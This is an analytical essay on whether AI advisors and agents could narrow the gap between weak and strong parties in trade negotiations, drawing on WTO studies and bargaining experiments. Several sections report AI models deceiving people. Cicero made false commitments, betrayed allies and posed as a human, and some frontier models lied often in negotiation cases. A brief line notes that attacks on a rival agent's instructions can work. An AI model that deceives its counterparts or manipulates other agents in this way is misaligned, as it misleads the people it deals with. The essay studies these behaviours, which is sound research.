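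An AI advisor could draft a series of fallback positions and check each one against what every member has said it needs. The members would still have to approve them, which means admitting to one another what they would give up. If the finished list leaked, a counterparty would know the coalition's limits and could demand the last fallback from the start, as in the fishing example.

Members must also be able to trust whoever speaks for them. Some coalitions rotate the role alphabetically and end up with a spokesperson who lacks the necessary expertise. Others choose a capable country that concentrates on its own interests. Representatives sometimes fail to report back from the small meetings where countries strike deals. Software can turn a representative's notes into a briefing for forty capitals within minutes, but only if the representative shares them.

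The G20 group of developing countries, which formed in 2003 to press for farm reform in rich countries, had better analytical support. Brazilian research institutes supplied it with analysis, and interviewees praised its well-researched positions. However, its members included Brazil and India, whose size helped the group withstand pressure on members to leave. The case therefore can't show how much good analysis achieves for a coalition without a large market.

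The Cotton Four (Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali) campaigned at the WTO against subsidies for cotton farmers in the United States and elsewhere. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* (Jones, Deere-Birkbeck and Woods, 2010) reports that the world cotton price halved between 1997 and 2002, partly because of such subsidies. Eight people in Benin's trade ministry worked on multilateral trade, none of them full time. Benin's ambassador in Geneva, Samuel Amehou, visited every delegation there and became known as "Mister Cotton".

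The four countries won aid for their cotton sectors and a seat in the small meetings on agriculture, but by 2011 they had not won any cut in American subsidies. One senior diplomat told Deere Birkbeck and Harbourd that "even the tiniest state with a fine 'wordsmith' can win a debate", but that winning a negotiation is different. AI advisors are very good wordsmiths, but the diplomat's remark is a reason to doubt that this skill will equalise outcomes.

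### What small delegations lack

Jones and colleagues also conducted what they describe as the first systematic study of how negotiators from small states see their difficulties. In 2008 they sent a survey to 374 people in 61 small developing countries. On average, 84 people (22%) answered each question, and the answers covered 30 countries. They also interviewed 38 ambassadors and negotiators and studied seven countries in more detail.

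| What survey respondents reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Three or fewer full-time officials on trade negotiations in the lead ministry | 36 of 78 |
| Nobody working full time on trade negotiations in Geneva | 17 of 62 |
| Government studies of economic impact are missing, poor or very poor | 40 of 83 |
| The capital responds to reports from its mission only sometimes or less often | 46 of 74 |

These are respondents' perceptions, and Jones and colleagues warn that the sample is not fully representative. More than a quarter of respondents worked for companies or NGOs, and some countries had several respondents while others had one.

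The interviews suggest that negotiators would welcome analysis. Of the 34 interviewed, 11 said they had too few people to make sense of the information they already received. One thought there were enough studies but "someone has to filter the information", which AI advisors do well. Fifteen wanted better studies of how a change in trade rules would affect their own economy, which are harder for an advisor to provide because the local data may not exist. Eight wanted to know more about the other side's interests.

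A more basic problem is that many delegations don't know what they want. Only 9 of 31 interviewees had specific negotiating aims that served a longer-term economic strategy. About half gave vague answers such as "furthering development aspirations". An AI advisor given such a vague aim would probably still produce a sensible-looking list of priorities, and a busy delegation might adopt it without asking whether its farmers or finance ministry agreed.

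Donors paid for training, advisers, studies and better statistics in Ghana, but the improvements in its negotiating capacity did not last. Its trade team had five people, whom the government often moved to other posts, and senior politicians showed little interest. Mauritius, by contrast, kept about ten experienced negotiators in place through changes of government, and its sugar and textile companies knew what they needed from each negotiation. An AI advisor would presumably be much more useful to Mauritius than to Ghana, so even among weaker states the benefits could go mainly to those already well organised.

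Many of the negotiators also felt threatened. Jones and Deere Birkbeck (2011), in a briefing paper on the same research, quote one who said of larger states that "they can hold us by the necks because they have development finance". Analysis could show such a delegation whether a threat is likely to be real. This may help a good deal if fear makes the delegation give up too early, but it doesn't reduce the country's dependence on aid.

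Small states face offers as well as threats. Papua New Guinea, one of the seven countries that Jones and colleagues studied, left its regional bloc during trade talks with the EU and signed a separate agreement that gave its tuna exporters significant concessions. This may have been good negotiating for the country, and an AI advisor serving only Papua New Guinea might well have recommended it, whatever the effect on the other islands. If every member of a coalition has its own advisor, each may receive accurate advice about when leaving is in its own interest.

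### When the other side pays for the advice

Small states often get expertise from the governments they negotiate with. In the survey, 78 of 80 respondents said their country used consultants provided by donors. During trade talks between the EU and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, 9 of the 18 Brussels representatives interviewed relied on the EU as a primary source of information. The EU and other donors also paid much of the core budget of the Caribbean countries' joint negotiating body, including some salaries. A former minister asked how much influence the region could have in that position.

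The conflict of interest is clear, but there is less evidence of actual bias. Of the respondents whose countries used donors' consultants, 97% called them helpful or very helpful. In interviews, however, negotiators complained that studies reflected donors' assumptions and agendas. One Caribbean negotiator warned of "Trojan horses" and said that rich countries had tried to influence a coalition of small economies by doing calculations for it that it couldn't do itself. A delegation that can't do the calculations can't easily tell whether the results are slanted, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

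The same conflict would arise if a donor government paid for a small state's AI advisor or chose the company that ran it. The risk might be greater, since a delegation would have to tell the advisor its priorities and limits to get useful advice. Jones and colleagues recommend that donors channel their support through independent third parties and let recipients choose their own experts. They cite a project that the European Commission partly funded but the Commonwealth Secretariat and its French-speaking counterpart managed.

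### Legal aid as a precedent

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which opened in Geneva in 2001, is probably the closest precedent for giving weak delegations expert help at low cost. It advises developing countries on WTO law and represents them in disputes for reduced fees. The centre is independent of the WTO, and both rich and developing countries fund it. Its lawyers work for the country that asks for help, even against governments that fund the centre.

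There is some evidence that legal expertise changes outcomes. In a 2009 study, Marc Busch, Eric Reinhardt and Gregory Shaffer surveyed WTO delegations about their legal capacity and compared the answers with the use of anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such duties and less likely to face them. The second finding is more relevant to AI advisors because it suggests that expertise can deter a stronger party before any dispute begins.

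Expertise counts for more before a tribunal than in a negotiation. WTO panels have to consider each side's arguments and give reasons for their decisions, whereas a negotiator can hear an excellent argument and still refuse. But WTO disputes usually involve negotiation too, since Odell notes that parties have settled or dropped most of them before the legal process finished. A country with a strong case has a better alternative to a bad settlement, so an AI advisor that helped a small state build such a case could improve its bargaining position even if its market did not grow.

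However, even with legal help available, Antigua and Barbuda was the only small state that had ever brought a WTO dispute by mid-2009, eight years after the centre opened. Jones and colleagues list several reasons, including the remaining costs, the difficulty of spotting violations and the fear of angering a powerful trading partner. Many of these states also depend on trade preferences that WTO law doesn't protect. An AI advisor might help with the costs and with spotting violations.

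Antigua won its case against American restrictions on internet gambling but could not make the United States comply. The WTO's main sanction is to let the winner raise trade barriers against the loser, and barriers in a market of fewer than 100,000 people hardly affect the United States.

Brazil had more success than the Cotton Four against American cotton subsidies. It challenged the subsidies in a WTO dispute, won, and obtained permission to retaliate. In 2014 it ended the dispute in return for a payment of $300 million. The Cotton Four also had good arguments against the subsidies, but retaliation by Benin, one of its members, would have cost American exporters almost nothing.

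## Experiments that give human players an AI advisor

Experiments that assign AI help at random come closer than a real WTO conference can to showing how the Cotton Four would have done with better analysis. In the few such experiments, good software helped people less than one might expect, partly because they often didn't follow its advice. The best evidence that advice helps novices catch up with experts comes from only a dozen board games.

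### Three kinds of help in a trading game

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and analysed the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The advisor recommended a move, the coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the delegate made the move itself without giving the player a veto. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players chose on each turn whether to use the help available.

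The rules come from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Players start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decide simultaneously whether to accept. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game lasts nine turns, three per player, and players' earnings depend on how much they have increased the value of their chips.

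Suppose it is A's turn. A values blue chips at $0.90 and red ones at $0.20, so A wants to swap red for blue. B happens to value red at $0.60 and blue at $0.30, but A doesn't know this. C values blue more than red and will refuse. A could make either of these offers:

| A's offer | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red for 5 blue | $3.50 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| 7 red for 5 blue | $3.10 | $2.70 | $5.80 |

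People tend to propose even swaps like the first, while the AI more often proposed larger, uneven trades like the second. These trades gave the proposer slightly less but created more value in total. The second offer is also less likely to be refused. If B had valued red at $0.35 and blue at $0.40, B would have refused the even swap but accepted seven red chips for five blue ones.

In the advisor game, A might see the second offer on screen with a short explanation, and could send, change or ignore it. In the coach game, A would draft the even swap and then read a comment suggesting a bigger trade. The delegate would send the second offer itself.

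### Small gains, except perhaps from delegates

Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the share it achieved of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. Human groups without AI, from the earlier study by Qian and colleagues, reached 53.7%. Simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents did somewhat better, reaching 59.5%. The table gives the results when people had access to the AI.

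| Kind of help | Change in group score, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Offers made with AI help | Players who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 (−7.2 to +8.4) | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 (−5.2 to +10.4) | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 (+0.6 to +16.2) | 49% | 19% |

The other 21% of players would have preferred no AI. Most players therefore did not prefer the kind of help that seemed to work best.

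The delegate result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but testing three kinds of help raises the chance of a false positive. After a standard correction, the p-value is 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. The advisor result is also uncertain. The best estimate is almost zero, but the data are compatible with a useful benefit or a loss of similar size.

The comparison with groups that had no AI has another problem, because those groups played in a different study. Zhu and colleagues write that the pay was identical, with a base payment of $10, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. The 72 earlier groups were also divided equally between games with two, three and four colours, which differ in difficulty. Comparing the three kinds of help avoids this problem, since the same people tried all three. Oddly, though, groups with delegates scored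 about 62%, more than the simulated groups of AI agents, even though people made half of the offers themselves. People and AI may complement each other, or the delegate groups may have scored this high partly by chance.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about weaker delegations is that all three players always had the same access to AI, and none had a structural advantage such as a large market. It therefore can't show what happens when only stronger parties have AI advisors, or whether equal access would help a weaker party catch up.

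### Why good advice goes unused

Players in the advisor game made 45% of their offers without consulting the advisor. When they did consult it, they sent its recommendation unchanged 71% of the time. Those who edited an offer made it smaller more often than they made it larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed a drafted offer after reading its comments, and players deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept their first decision 96% of the time.

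Zhu and colleagues conclude that delegates did better because people could not water down the delegates' offers. This is plausible but probably explains only part of the difference. If players sent 71% of the advisor's recommendations unchanged and consulted it for 55% of their offers, about 39% of all offers in the advisor game were pure AI offers. In the delegate game the figure was 49%. This ten-point difference seems too small to turn almost no benefit into a 16% improvement.

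Many players wanted to stay in charge. One who liked the advisor best wrote, "I still have full control." Another said they didn't trust AI and could make better decisions alone. This caution was reasonable, since the instructions did not mention that the AI was better at the game than most people. Players who trusted AI more beforehand also used it more. Time pressure contributed too, because the AI took over 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to answer. The delay was especially awkward for players who had to draft an offer, wait for the coach and then revise it.

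A diplomat would have more time but no better evidence of the advisor's quality, because treaty talks have no score that shows whether its past advice was good. People may accept AI proposals more readily when they lose nothing by refusing. In an experiment by Yang and Nyarko, pairs who had already agreed on a deal accepted a neutral AI's revised version 87% of the time, and those who refused kept their original deal.

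Advice may also make people less likely to accept offers. In the advisor game, players who used the AI to respond to offers accepted 40% of them, compared with 50% for players who decided alone. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since players chose when to use the advisor. If advice does make delegations more selective, it could make agreement harder in a body that works by consensus, even if each delegation gets good advice.

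### Do players without AI benefit from other people's AI?

In the delegate game, players who made all their own offers averaged 21.8% of their group's possible gains, compared with 17.9% for players in the groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues calculate this as a 21.6% improvement. These players also did slightly better than those who used the delegate, who averaged 20.1%. If the effect is real, a delegation that can't afford AI might still benefit when others use it.

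The evidence for this is weak, with a p-value of 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after. Players also chose whether to delegate, so good bargainers may have been less likely to do so. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that the advisor game also had plenty of good AI offers, yet players there who made their own offers averaged only 16.2%. A player's gains also did not clearly increase with the number of AI offers that opponents made. However, trades that people proposed themselves created 16% more value in the delegate game than in the advisor game, perhaps because people had learned from the delegates' bolder offers.

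The AI also had a reason to be generous here, because it was instructed to make offers that others would probably accept, and any player could refuse an offer and propose something else. A large state that controls the final text can leave a small state with much less.

Zhu and colleagues also kept players' use of AI secret from the others in the group. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested what happens when people believe they are facing an AI. Groups of three repeatedly divided 12 points, and any two players could close a deal without the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round.

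Most of that loss came from players labelled AI receiving less in the agreements they joined, rather than from being left out. They took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. In their opening proposals, players labelled human who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf.

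A country that sent an AI delegate to bargain might therefore get worse terms. An AI advisor is much less visible, and Godazgar and colleagues did not test how people treat a human negotiator who is known to take AI advice. If people also gave such negotiators worse terms, this would mostly affect small delegations that openly rely on AI because they lack staff.

### When only one side has AI

The podcast page *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* summarises an experiment in which 120 experienced negotiators simulated complex business deals, with a language model available to one side, both sides or neither. Buyers gained 48.2% more than sellers when only buyers had the model, and sellers gained 40.6% more than buyers when only sellers had it. When both sides had it, joint gains were 84.4% higher than without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

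These results fit both hypotheses. Unequal access created a large gap, which almost disappeared when both sides had access. Joint gains also rose even though the two sides shared less information, which suggests that AI can help negotiators find good trades without revealing as much. That would help a weak party that has reason to fear disclosure.

However, the published comparison is between the two sides, so it doesn't show whether the side without AI lost anything. Suppose each side would have gained 50 points without AI. If buyers with AI get 74 and sellers still get 50, buyers are 48% ahead but sellers have lost nothing. If buyers get 60 and sellers get 40, buyers are 50% ahead and sellers have lost 10 points. The second outcome would be much more worrying for a small state.

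The experiment was also small. If the 60 pairs were divided evenly among the four arrangements, each arrangement had only 15 pairs. The summary mentions no difference in power between buyers and sellers. It is encouraging that equal access produced equal gains, but this may not hold when one party can easily walk away and the other can't.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

The board game Diplomacy is probably the closest laboratory match to coalition politics. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and a player wins by capturing 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Attacks often fail without support from another player's units, so players exchange private messages each turn. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

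Like delegates at a summit, Diplomacy players make deals in private and have to judge whom to believe. But the game has one winner, and every supply centre that one player gains is unavailable to the rest. A treaty can leave everyone better off, and when it requires consensus, a party that would lose from it can refuse to sign.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that combined a language model with a program for planning moves. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played several games. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them.

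Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games without human players, varying what copies of Cicero could write to one another. The most useful kind of message gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random old messages, and that difference could have been due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. So the starting position mattered far more than talk between equally skilled players, much as structural power may matter more than eloquence at the WTO.

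In games with human players, skill made a large difference from some starting positions but not others. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, compared with 7.9 for Cicero, while the averages for Italy were 3.9 and 4.1. An advisor with Cicero's judgment might therefore greatly improve results from some weak positions and do little for others, although each average comes from few games.

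Cicero was less persuasive than people. Human players changed their plans to follow a suggested move 21% of the time when the suggestion came from another human, and 11% of the time when it came from Cicero. Cicero was built on a 2022 language model, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how persuasive current AI systems would be.

### Lies in the game

Wongkamjan and colleagues also checked whether players kept their commitments. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8% of its messages to people, and people broke one in 1.5% of their messages to other people. About half of the cases that the automatic check flagged were errors, so the exact rates are unreliable. Most messages also contain no promise, which makes every rate look low.

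Cicero did deceive players, even if the rate was low. *AI Deception* (2023) reproduces messages from Cicero's original games in which it made a commitment it never intended to keep, and others in which it betrayed allies once they were no longer useful. It also pretended to be a person with a girlfriend to explain why it had been away. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often Cicero deceived people.

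In the 24 games, the human players marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming ones they believed were lies. They lied in about 5% of their messages to the AI, Cicero, and 2% of their messages to other people. They also suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected humans, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments. If diplomats behave the same way, they would lie more to an AI delegate than to the ambassador it replaces.

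People were very bad at spotting lies. They suspected 162 messages from other humans, but only five were lies, and random guessing would have caught about three. They missed 40 other lies.

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for offers that are too good to be true. It uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to calculate how much the recipient of a proposal would gain if the sender kept its word, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain from the betrayal. A small classifier combines these three values with the wording of the message. They tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies.

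| Lie detector | Lies caught | Share of accusations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, in the 24 games with Cicero | 5 of 45 | 3% |
| Small language model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 44 of 80 | 10% |
| Detector using Cicero's estimates | 19 of 80 | 95% |

The language model flagged almost half of all messages, which makes its warnings nearly useless. The specialised detector missed three in four lies but raised only one false alarm. In a second set of games, 73% of its flags were correct. For a diplomat, missing a bluff is probably better than wrongly accusing a partner of bad faith, which can do more harm. The language model is small and old, and a current one might do much better.

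Such a detector would be hard to use in treaty talks. It needs a numerical estimate of what each move is worth to each player, which is much harder to produce for a paragraph on climate finance than for a game with a score. It also works best on specific proposals. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no concrete move for the software to analyse, and many diplomatic deceptions, such as false excuses or feigned loyalty, are similarly vague. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector only on recorded games, so it is unclear whether live players would heed its warnings.

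### Does advice help novices catch up?

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an advisor. Some of the 41 players they recruited for 12 games were experienced, and others were so new that they didn't know the rules. On each turn, the software randomly gave a player suggested moves, messages, both or neither.

Players did best on turns when they received both kinds of advice. Suggested moves alone helped slightly, but suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The effects were small. A turn without advice lowered a player's expected result by about 0.05 supply centres, or less than one centre over a typical game. This may understate the benefit, because players can use what they learned from one turn's advice on the next turn.

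Novices followed 33% of the suggested moves, while experienced players followed 6%. Gu and colleagues report that advised novices reached the level of experienced players and sometimes beat them. Novices received both kinds of advice in five games. A novice was eliminated in only one of these, although three or four of the seven players are usually eliminated. In the other four, the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with.

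This is the most direct evidence that an AI advisor can narrow a gap in skill, but it is limited. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the statistical model estimates one effect of advice for all players, so it can't show whether novices gained more than experts. The evidence that they did comes mainly from the five games. Experts may also have gained little because they ignored the advice rather than because it was no use to them. Cicero itself played in these games and won eight of the 12, so experienced players had room to improve.

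Players were sometimes right to ignore the advice. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. The advisor suggested sending Russia evasive excuses. Turkey had a unit next to Warsaw, so the player asked Turkey for support instead and kept the city. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the advisor sometimes recommended attacking a country that the player wanted as an ally. It found strong moves for the current turn but didn't account for the player's longer-term plans.

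In the chip-trading experiment, players who found the games more mentally demanding earned less on average, and those who wanted AI help reported more mental effort than those who wanted none. The people who struggle most may therefore be the most willing to accept help, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether advice improved their results more than other people's.

### From players to diplomats

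Chip traders earned an average bonus of $4.50, and Diplomacy players received $70 plus up to $29 for doing well. Higher stakes might make people consider advice more carefully, or make them more reluctant to follow it. A diplomat who makes a poor concession on an AI system's recommendation will have to explain it to a minister, and the recommendation will not be much of a defence. Keeping to the usual position is easier to defend, even if the result is worse. This gives diplomats a reason chip traders lacked for overriding bold advice.

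Diplomats also can't accept every good trade they find. A chip trader can swap seven red chips for five blue ones in seconds, but a delegate may need permission from the capital to give up one paragraph for another. Trades that an AI advisor finds on the final night of talks may therefore come too late. The advisor would probably be more useful months earlier, when ministries write the delegation's instructions and can still allow for trades.

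In the chip game, the AI received each player's exact values for every colour. Few governments could tell an advisor so precisely what they want, and the small-state trade negotiators whom Jones and colleagues interviewed often had only vague aims. Large ministries that can consult economists and industry groups are better able to give an advisor clear aims, so the same software may give better advice to a stronger country.

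Long relationships change how well boldness and deception work. The chip traders played only three games together and could not talk. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the small, even swaps people prefer may build trust, which is useless in a short game but very valuable to delegates who meet every year. An advisor that maximises immediate gain could damage a relationship that a small country will need at the next summit. Lying is also riskier when the same people meet again, so diplomats may lie less than Diplomacy players do.

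Most ambassadors have more in common with the experienced players, who rejected 94% of the moves that Cicero suggested, than with the novices. Some members of very small delegations are also experienced, but they have to cover many subjects. A negotiator who has attended every summit since 1995 may know how a chair will handle a dispute and still be a novice on the accounting rules for carbon markets. If novices do gain the most from AI advice, it would help such a negotiator mainly on the subjects for which a larger delegation would have sent a specialist.

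## Experiments in which AI agents of unequal quality bargain

Delegations' AI advisors will differ in quality, so it matters how much a weaker system hurts the side that relies on it. The best evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other on people's behalf. Stronger models usually get better terms, and in a market with real goods, the people with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they had done worse. A weak advisor would probably do less damage than a weak agent, because a diplomat can overrule an advisor.

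### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. In interviews of less than ten minutes, the employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

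Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know how the markets differed.

People with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic points out that Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, in which case these estimates are somewhat too high.

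When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the Haiku buyer's disadvantage, because the two groups of deals may have involved different items. The estimate for identical items implies that a Haiku buyer would pay about $2.45 more than an Opus buyer.

### A loss that nobody notices

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

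The survey included so few people that it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Still, one might expect people to notice the loss, because employees took part in about five deals each in the real market, and losing $2.50 per deal would cost someone around $13 of a $100 budget.

A delegation would find such a loss even harder to notice, because Anthropic could measure it only by running the same market several times, and each summit happens once. Under consensus, a small state's main protection is its right to refuse a bad text, but it will use that right only if it recognises that the text is bad. A government that is happy with a weak advisor also has no reason to look for a better one. The trade negotiators who praised their donors' consultants were in a similar position.

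A delegation could give two different models the same draft and compare their advice. It could also test an advisor on a past negotiation, although the model may remember the outcome from its training data. Both checks take little effort and could reveal that one system misses things the other finds, but they wouldn't measure how much a delegation loses by using a weak advisor.

### What instructions can change

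Some Project Deal participants told their agents to bargain hard. Those who were selling got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. They also didn't significantly increase an item's chance of selling or reduce what buyers paid.

In a competition at MIT, instructions mattered more. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so agents could trade concessions across them (logrolling).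 This version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that a later version covers 182,812.

Agents with warmer (friendlier and more empathetic) instructions reached deals more often. In negotiations with several issues, they also created more value and earned more. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less and did not create significantly more value, while more dominant agents claimed more. Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing failed talks.

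The better a delegation's alternative to a deal, the less reason it has to choose a warm agent over a dominant one. Suppose a warm agent gets a deal worth 50 points in 90% of its talks, and a dominant agent gets one worth 60 points in 70%. If the delegation gets nothing when talks fail, the warm agent averages 45 points and the dominant one 42. If the delegation has an alternative worth 30 points, the dominant agent does better, averaging 51 points to the warm agent's 48.

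A refusal also does little harm when the parties can soon try again. In the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues designed, custom-built statistical agents made aggressive offers that other players often refused, but the agents still earned more than people or language models did.

The MIT results don't necessarily contradict Project Deal. Competitors had five days to test and refine their final instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees gave theirs in a short interview before trading with colleagues. The competition's more than 100,000 negotiations also made much smaller effects detectable. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that attacks on a rival agent's instructions, a tactic unrelated to ordinary diplomacy, can be highly effective.

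Good instructions take time and skill but little money, which is encouraging for small delegations. The winning agent combined a standard method of preparing for negotiations with techniques specific to AI. However, because all the agents used the same model, the competition didn't test whether good instructions can make up for a weaker model.

### Do stronger models bargain better?

Unlike Anthropic, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* that better language models do not negotiate better. They had AI agents haggle over a house that the seller would sell for at least $225,000 and the buyer would buy for at most $235,000. In an earlier study with the same limits, people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. The AI agents' typical price was between $225,000 and $228,500, depending on the model.

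Shah and colleagues' results are weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, because they tested only four small OpenAI models and each one bargained with a copy of itself. When two copies divide $10,000, the model averages $5,000 across both roles, however well it negotiates. Such a test can reveal a model's habits but not which model would beat another.

Experiments that match different models against each other find clear gaps in how well they bargain. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in three games (haggling over a price, dividing a pot and exchanging goods). In the price game, each model played 120 times as buyer and 120 times as seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both, although general benchmarks rank it close to GPT-4.1, which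 did much better.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on cases from business-school negotiation courses. One case is a job offer with several issues. The table compares pairs of trained students with pairs of agents using the same model by the share of the greatest possible joint gain they achieved. In the last column, the agents also had software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round.

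| Negotiators | Share of possible joint gain | With planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 87% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

The software cut the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21 percentage points to 11. This partly supports the equalising hypothesis, because a delegation with a weaker model might recover about half of its disadvantage through better software. The software's extra steps also made some weaker models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were right 80% of the time without the software and 57% with it, so a delegation should check any figures that such a system produces.

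GPT-5 also negotiated against the students. When they bargained only over the price of a property, it took 60% of the surplus. The students were always the sellers, which may explain part of that advantage. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54%, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's 46%. The students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning software. Treaty talks are more like the job negotiation, so these results don't suggest that the best models of late 2025 would have outclassed a well-prepared diplomat.

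Some of the stronger models lied often. Using other AI models as judges, Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, but only 11% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Lying more was associated with only a small gain, about 3 percentage points more of the surplus even at the largest possible difference in lie rates.

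A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict the share of the surplus it will win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, GPT-5.2 won 65% of the surplus as a seller and 52% as a buyer against its smaller relative, GPT-5-mini. But Alibaba's leading model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% as a seller against the leading models of Google and OpenAI. Copies of Qwen3-Max bargaining with each other had captured almost 99% of the possible joint gain, so its weakness as a seller was in claiming value rather than creating it.

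Weaker models can lose money as well as get a small share. In the same experiments, the three oldest models reached deals that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, even though agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The three leading models never reached such deals. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36%. The MIT competition used that model for every agent, so its findings about warmth and dominance may not hold for better models.

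The same model may also bargain differently in different languages. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that negotiations in one of its games took significantly longer in Punjabi than in English. It warns that a model may cooperate in English but become hostile or perform worse in another language. A delegation that doesn't work in English should therefore test an advisor in the language it will use.

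### Do AI agents use leverage?

If AI agents ignored leverage, relying on them would help weak states, because a strong state's agent would not use its advantage. Shah and colleagues tested whether agents respond to leverage by rewriting the instructions for the house sale. A strong seller had many interested buyers and no hurry, while a weak one had to sell during a recession. A strong buyer had other houses to choose from, while a weak one had young children and no other options. They also ran one scenario in which both sides were strong and one in which both were weak. The table shows the median price when only one side's position changed and the agents had details about the house.

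| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyers showed the expected advantage for strong agents, with strong buyers paying less than weak ones. Strong sellers did not get more than weak sellers with any model, and with o4-mini, weak sellers got $8,700 more than strong ones.

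The instructions may explain part of this. The seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum price stayed the same across scenarios. In bargaining theory, a better alternative to a deal helps mainly by changing those limits, so the "strong" seller lacked much of the usual advantage, though being able to wait should still have helped. The instructions also gave buyers a target price of $225,000, which may be why so many buyers opened there.

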